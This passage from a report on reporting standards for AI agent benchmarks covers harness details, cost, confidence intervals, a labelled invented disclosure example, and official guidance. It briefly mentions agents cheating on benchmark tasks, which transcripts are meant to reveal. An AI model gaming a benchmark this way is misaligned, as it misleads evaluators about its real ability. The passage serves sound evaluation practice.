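| Transcripts and the result of every trial | Readers can recount successes, recalculate intervals and look for cheating |

The flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka comes close to this standard. It gives a version number or commit for each of its six harnesses, the dates of every set of runs, and each container's processor cores and memory. It also reports that the seed numbers in its two larger experiments are labels that no code reads.

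One paper shows how its main results change under four rules for excluding runs. The choice of rule determines which run has the best score, but the spread between the agents' averages stays between 0.0095 and 0.0098. A reader who disagrees with the paper's rule can see that it hardly matters for comparing the agents. Another table separates the planned analyses from those added after seeing the data.

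The table should include the share of cached input, because providers charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored. In their runs with one model, the same job cost an average of $0.08 in the pi harness and $1.86 in Claude Code at list prices. The host read at least 97% of pi's input from its cache, compared with 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. With pi's share of cached input, Claude Code's runs would have cost about $0.20. Someone who repeated the experiment through another host could get a very different bill for the same tokens.

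In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the model's developer. A company that tests its own model has a reason to keep looking for a better setup when the score is low, but perhaps not when it is high.

### The statistics

Readers can't interpret a ± sign or an error bar unless the paper says what it shows. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo criticises AI companies for drawing bars of one standard error, often without a label. When scores follow a bell curve, such a bar contains the true value in about 68% of repeated studies, but readers tend to assume that it almost certainly contains it. For an agent that solves 350 of 500 tasks, the bar would run from 68% to 72%, while the 95% interval would run from 66% to 74%.

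Arawjo gives several examples of unclear error bars. Scale AI publishes scores with a ± that is labelled only as a "range" on its full leaderboard. Anthropic labelled some results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", so readers can't tell whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Read literally, the label also suggests that Anthropic resampled attempts while keeping the problems fixed, so the bars would leave out task noise.

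METR, by contrast, labels its error bars as 95% intervals. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the same in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

Readers can roughly double an error bar that shows one standard error to get a 95% interval. But if they double an unlabelled bar that already shows a 95% interval, they may dismiss a real difference.

Even when error bars are labelled, readers tend to treat values just inside the end of a bar as plausible and values just outside it as impossible. Arawjo suggests keeping the 95% interval solid and fading the colour towards the limits of a 99.9% interval. The idea comes from 2014 experiments by Correll and Gleicher, in which people drew more accurate conclusions from faded plots than from ordinary bars.

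A label that says "95% confidence interval" still leaves out much of what a reader needs:

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The estimate, such as average pass@1 | Readers may compare an average with a best-of-several score |
| The number of tasks and of trials per task | Readers may take 1,000 trials on 200 tasks for 1,000 independent results |
| The interval's level and method | One standard error looks like a 95% interval |
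| The unit of resampling: trials, tasks or groups of related tasks | Resampling only trials leaves out task noise, and resampling related tasks separately can make the interval too narrow |
| The sources of chance that the interval covers | Readers may think that it covers other tasks, harnesses or machines |
| The paired difference between agents, with its own interval | Readers have to judge by whether two intervals overlap, which is a poor test |
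| How many versions or comparisons the authors tried | The winner's lead looks larger than it is |

If a paper includes a file with each agent's result on every trial, readers can calculate the score, either kind of interval and the paired difference, even if the paper itself reports only a percentage. The file takes almost no work to publish, because the benchmark software already has to record the results to calculate the score.

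### An example of a disclosure statement

The following statement describes an invented evaluation of an invented model.

> We tested whether a self-check step helps a coding agent that uses the model Larch 2. We used all 200 tasks of FixBench 1.3, one from each of 200 projects, and the grader from the same release. The agent attempted every task five times with the step and five times without it, between 3 and 6 November 2026. It solved 61.4% of trials with the self-check (614 of 1,000; 95% confidence interval 55.9% to 66.9%) and 57.1% without it (571 of 1,000; 51.5% to 62.7%). The paired difference is 4.3 points (1.3 to 7.3). We calculated the intervals from task averages and the differences between them, so they cover run noise and task noise, but not other models, harnesses or machines. We chose this self-check from four designs tried on 40 tasks outside FixBench. We called the snapshot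 larch-2-2026-08-14 through its developer's interface, with high reasoning effort and up to 16,000 output tokens per response. The interface has no temperature or seed setting. Our seed, 11, sets only the order of the tasks. The harness is commit 7c1e04b. Its only tool is a shell, and it stops after 100 steps or 60 minutes. Each container had 4 processor cores, 4 GB of guaranteed memory and a kill limit of 12 GB, with no network access. Server errors ended 14 of the 2,000 trials. Under a rule we set beforehand, we repeated each of these once and counted the three that failed again as failures. Another 61 trials reached the time limit, and we graded their code as it stood. All trials together cost $1,240 at the list prices of 3 November, with 81% of input tokens read from the cache. Our repository contains the prompts, container digests, transcripts, code changes and result of every trial.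 We could not pin the provider's serving software or hardware, and we don't know whether either changed during the test. The provider plans to retire the snapshot in August 2027. After that, others can regrade the saved code changes but can't repeat the trials.

The last paragraph helps a team that gets a different score in early 2027. If the team's tasks, harness and containers match the published ones, the team knows that a change on the provider's servers could still explain the difference.

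Most of the setup can also go into a machine-readable file. Moghadasi and Ghaderi publish a template for one, along with small additions that make two open-source harnesses write the file at the end of each run. The template includes a container digest, a run date and the number of attempts per task, but it has no field for an interval or for memory limits, so evaluators should add both.

### What official and conference guidance covers

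Conferences have asked for some of this for years. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist when they submit a paper. As of 2025, its questions covered what variation the error bars capture, how they were calculated and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. An author who answers these questions properly avoids Arawjo's main complaint. But the checklist has to suit every kind of machine-learning paper, so it doesn't list the parts of an agent's harness. Moghadasi and Ghaderi have a similar objection to the older ML Reproducibility Checklist, whose questions about seeds, settings and hardware concern training runs.

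NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyze and report results. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors. Either is fine if the paper clearly labels which one it reports.

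In a second NIST document, AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's chance of a correct answer while allowing for differences in difficulty between questions. NIST reports that, in tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. It also shows how much of the variation in results comes from the questions.

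These gains depend on extra assumptions that a paper has to state. The three benchmarks also tested question answering, not agent tasks. For a single agent's score, others can more easily check the standard error of the task averages.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts or grading rules between runs record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can then judge how much of a high score might come from selection. The guide does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, but it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

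The guide also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. This goes further than disclosure, because others may be unable to repeat even a fully described evaluation.

ISED goes further on uncertainty by proposing confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval. ISED describes this as the range to expect with different but similar questions, so the interval is meant to include task noise.

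ISED then compares this model with one that scores 87 and suggests that neither may be better because their intervals overlap. That conclusion is right here, since even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did plus four more, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125. But overlap is a poor test in general, so guidance should recommend reporting the paired difference.

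For the harness, the most detailed proposal is the Harness Card from Zhang, Xu and colleagues. It has seven parts:

- **Execution:** the computing environment, network access, and time and step limits
- **Tools:** the list of tools, their format and how they report errors
- **Context:** the length limit, and how the harness shortens and retrieves earlier messages
- **Scheduling:** the agent's loop, retries and stopping rule
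- **Observability:** the logs that the harness saves
- **Verification:** self-checks, tests and checks of the output format
- **Governance:** permissions and points where a person must approve an action

Their example card for one of their own harnesses lists a limit of 50 steps, a cap of 32,000 tokens of context and three attempts after a tool error, among other settings. Readers can use these settings to explain why two harnesses might behave differently, but they would need more detail to rebuild either one. The card's minimum fields don't include the harness's commit, the system prompt, the container digest or the memory limits. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template includes the first three, though it allows a hash of the prompt instead of the full text.

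None of these documents covers everything in the two tables above. For a paper about an agent, a practical solution is to combine the template with the Harness Card and add the resource limits and statistical details.

### Objections to disclosure

Recording settings costs very little, although cost is the most common objection to disclosure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's additions to existing harnesses are about 30 lines of code each, and with them the harness records every run automatically. Disclosure doesn't require running more trials, which would cost money. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that authors leave out the cost of agent runs partly because it would make their results look expensive.

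Some researchers propose new experiments as well as disclosure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues want evaluators who compare models to test at least two models in at least two harnesses, which means at least four combinations. They put the cost of their own nine combinations at about $216, but they used only 100 tasks, and long tasks and expensive models could cost far more. The extra harness is worth paying for when a paper claims that one model is slightly better than another, but much less so when it tests a single finished product.

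Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle, since a company may regard its prompt and tools as part of what it sells. It can still publish a digest of the prompt, which lets the company, or an auditor with access, confirm later that nobody has changed the text. But a digest doesn't help outsiders run the agent or explain a gap like OpenSWE's 18 points.

A company that won't release its harness can also publish a score from a public harness, which outsiders can check. The score from the private harness still shows how the product performs. ISED suggests sharing sensitive details only with governments or independent evaluators. The public then has to trust their judgement, but someone other than the developer has seen the evidence.

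Once tasks are published, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and those models' scores then no longer measure how well they handle new tasks. ISED recommends keeping some tasks private and says that only withholding a large share of them reduces this risk substantially. Comparing scores on the public and private tasks can also reveal whether a model was trained on the public ones. For tests that involve weapons or cyberattacks, ISED advises against publishing the dataset. Evaluators can instead describe how they made and validated it, perhaps with a few artificial examples.

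Transcripts can leak tasks too, because they often contain both the instructions and a working solution. An evaluator who has to withhold them can still publish a table of per-task results, with a number in place of each task's name. Readers can use the table to recalculate intervals and, if each task keeps the same number for every agent, to make paired comparisons. They can't use it to find a faulty grader or an agent that cheated, so someone independent should have access to the transcripts.

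The last objection is that authors will fill in the forms without improving their evaluations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a paper could get full marks for disclosure and still describe a badly designed experiment. Their file-checking software would accept a temperature of 999, because it checks only that the value is a number. ISED warns that rigid rules may encourage gaming.

Specific questions are harder to answer without giving useful information. Authors can answer "Did you set a seed?" with "yes, 42" even if the seed never reached the model, but they have to look at the code to say what the seed controls. Some answers are also easy to check. Anyone can download a container and compare its digest with the published one, but readers can't test a claim that the authors "used the standard environment".

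Readers cannot check how many setups a team tried. A team could test ten harnesses, report only the best one and describe it perfectly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Publishing a dated plan with the harness commit, task list and intended comparison before the trials start would help, because readers could then check whether the paper reports the planned test.
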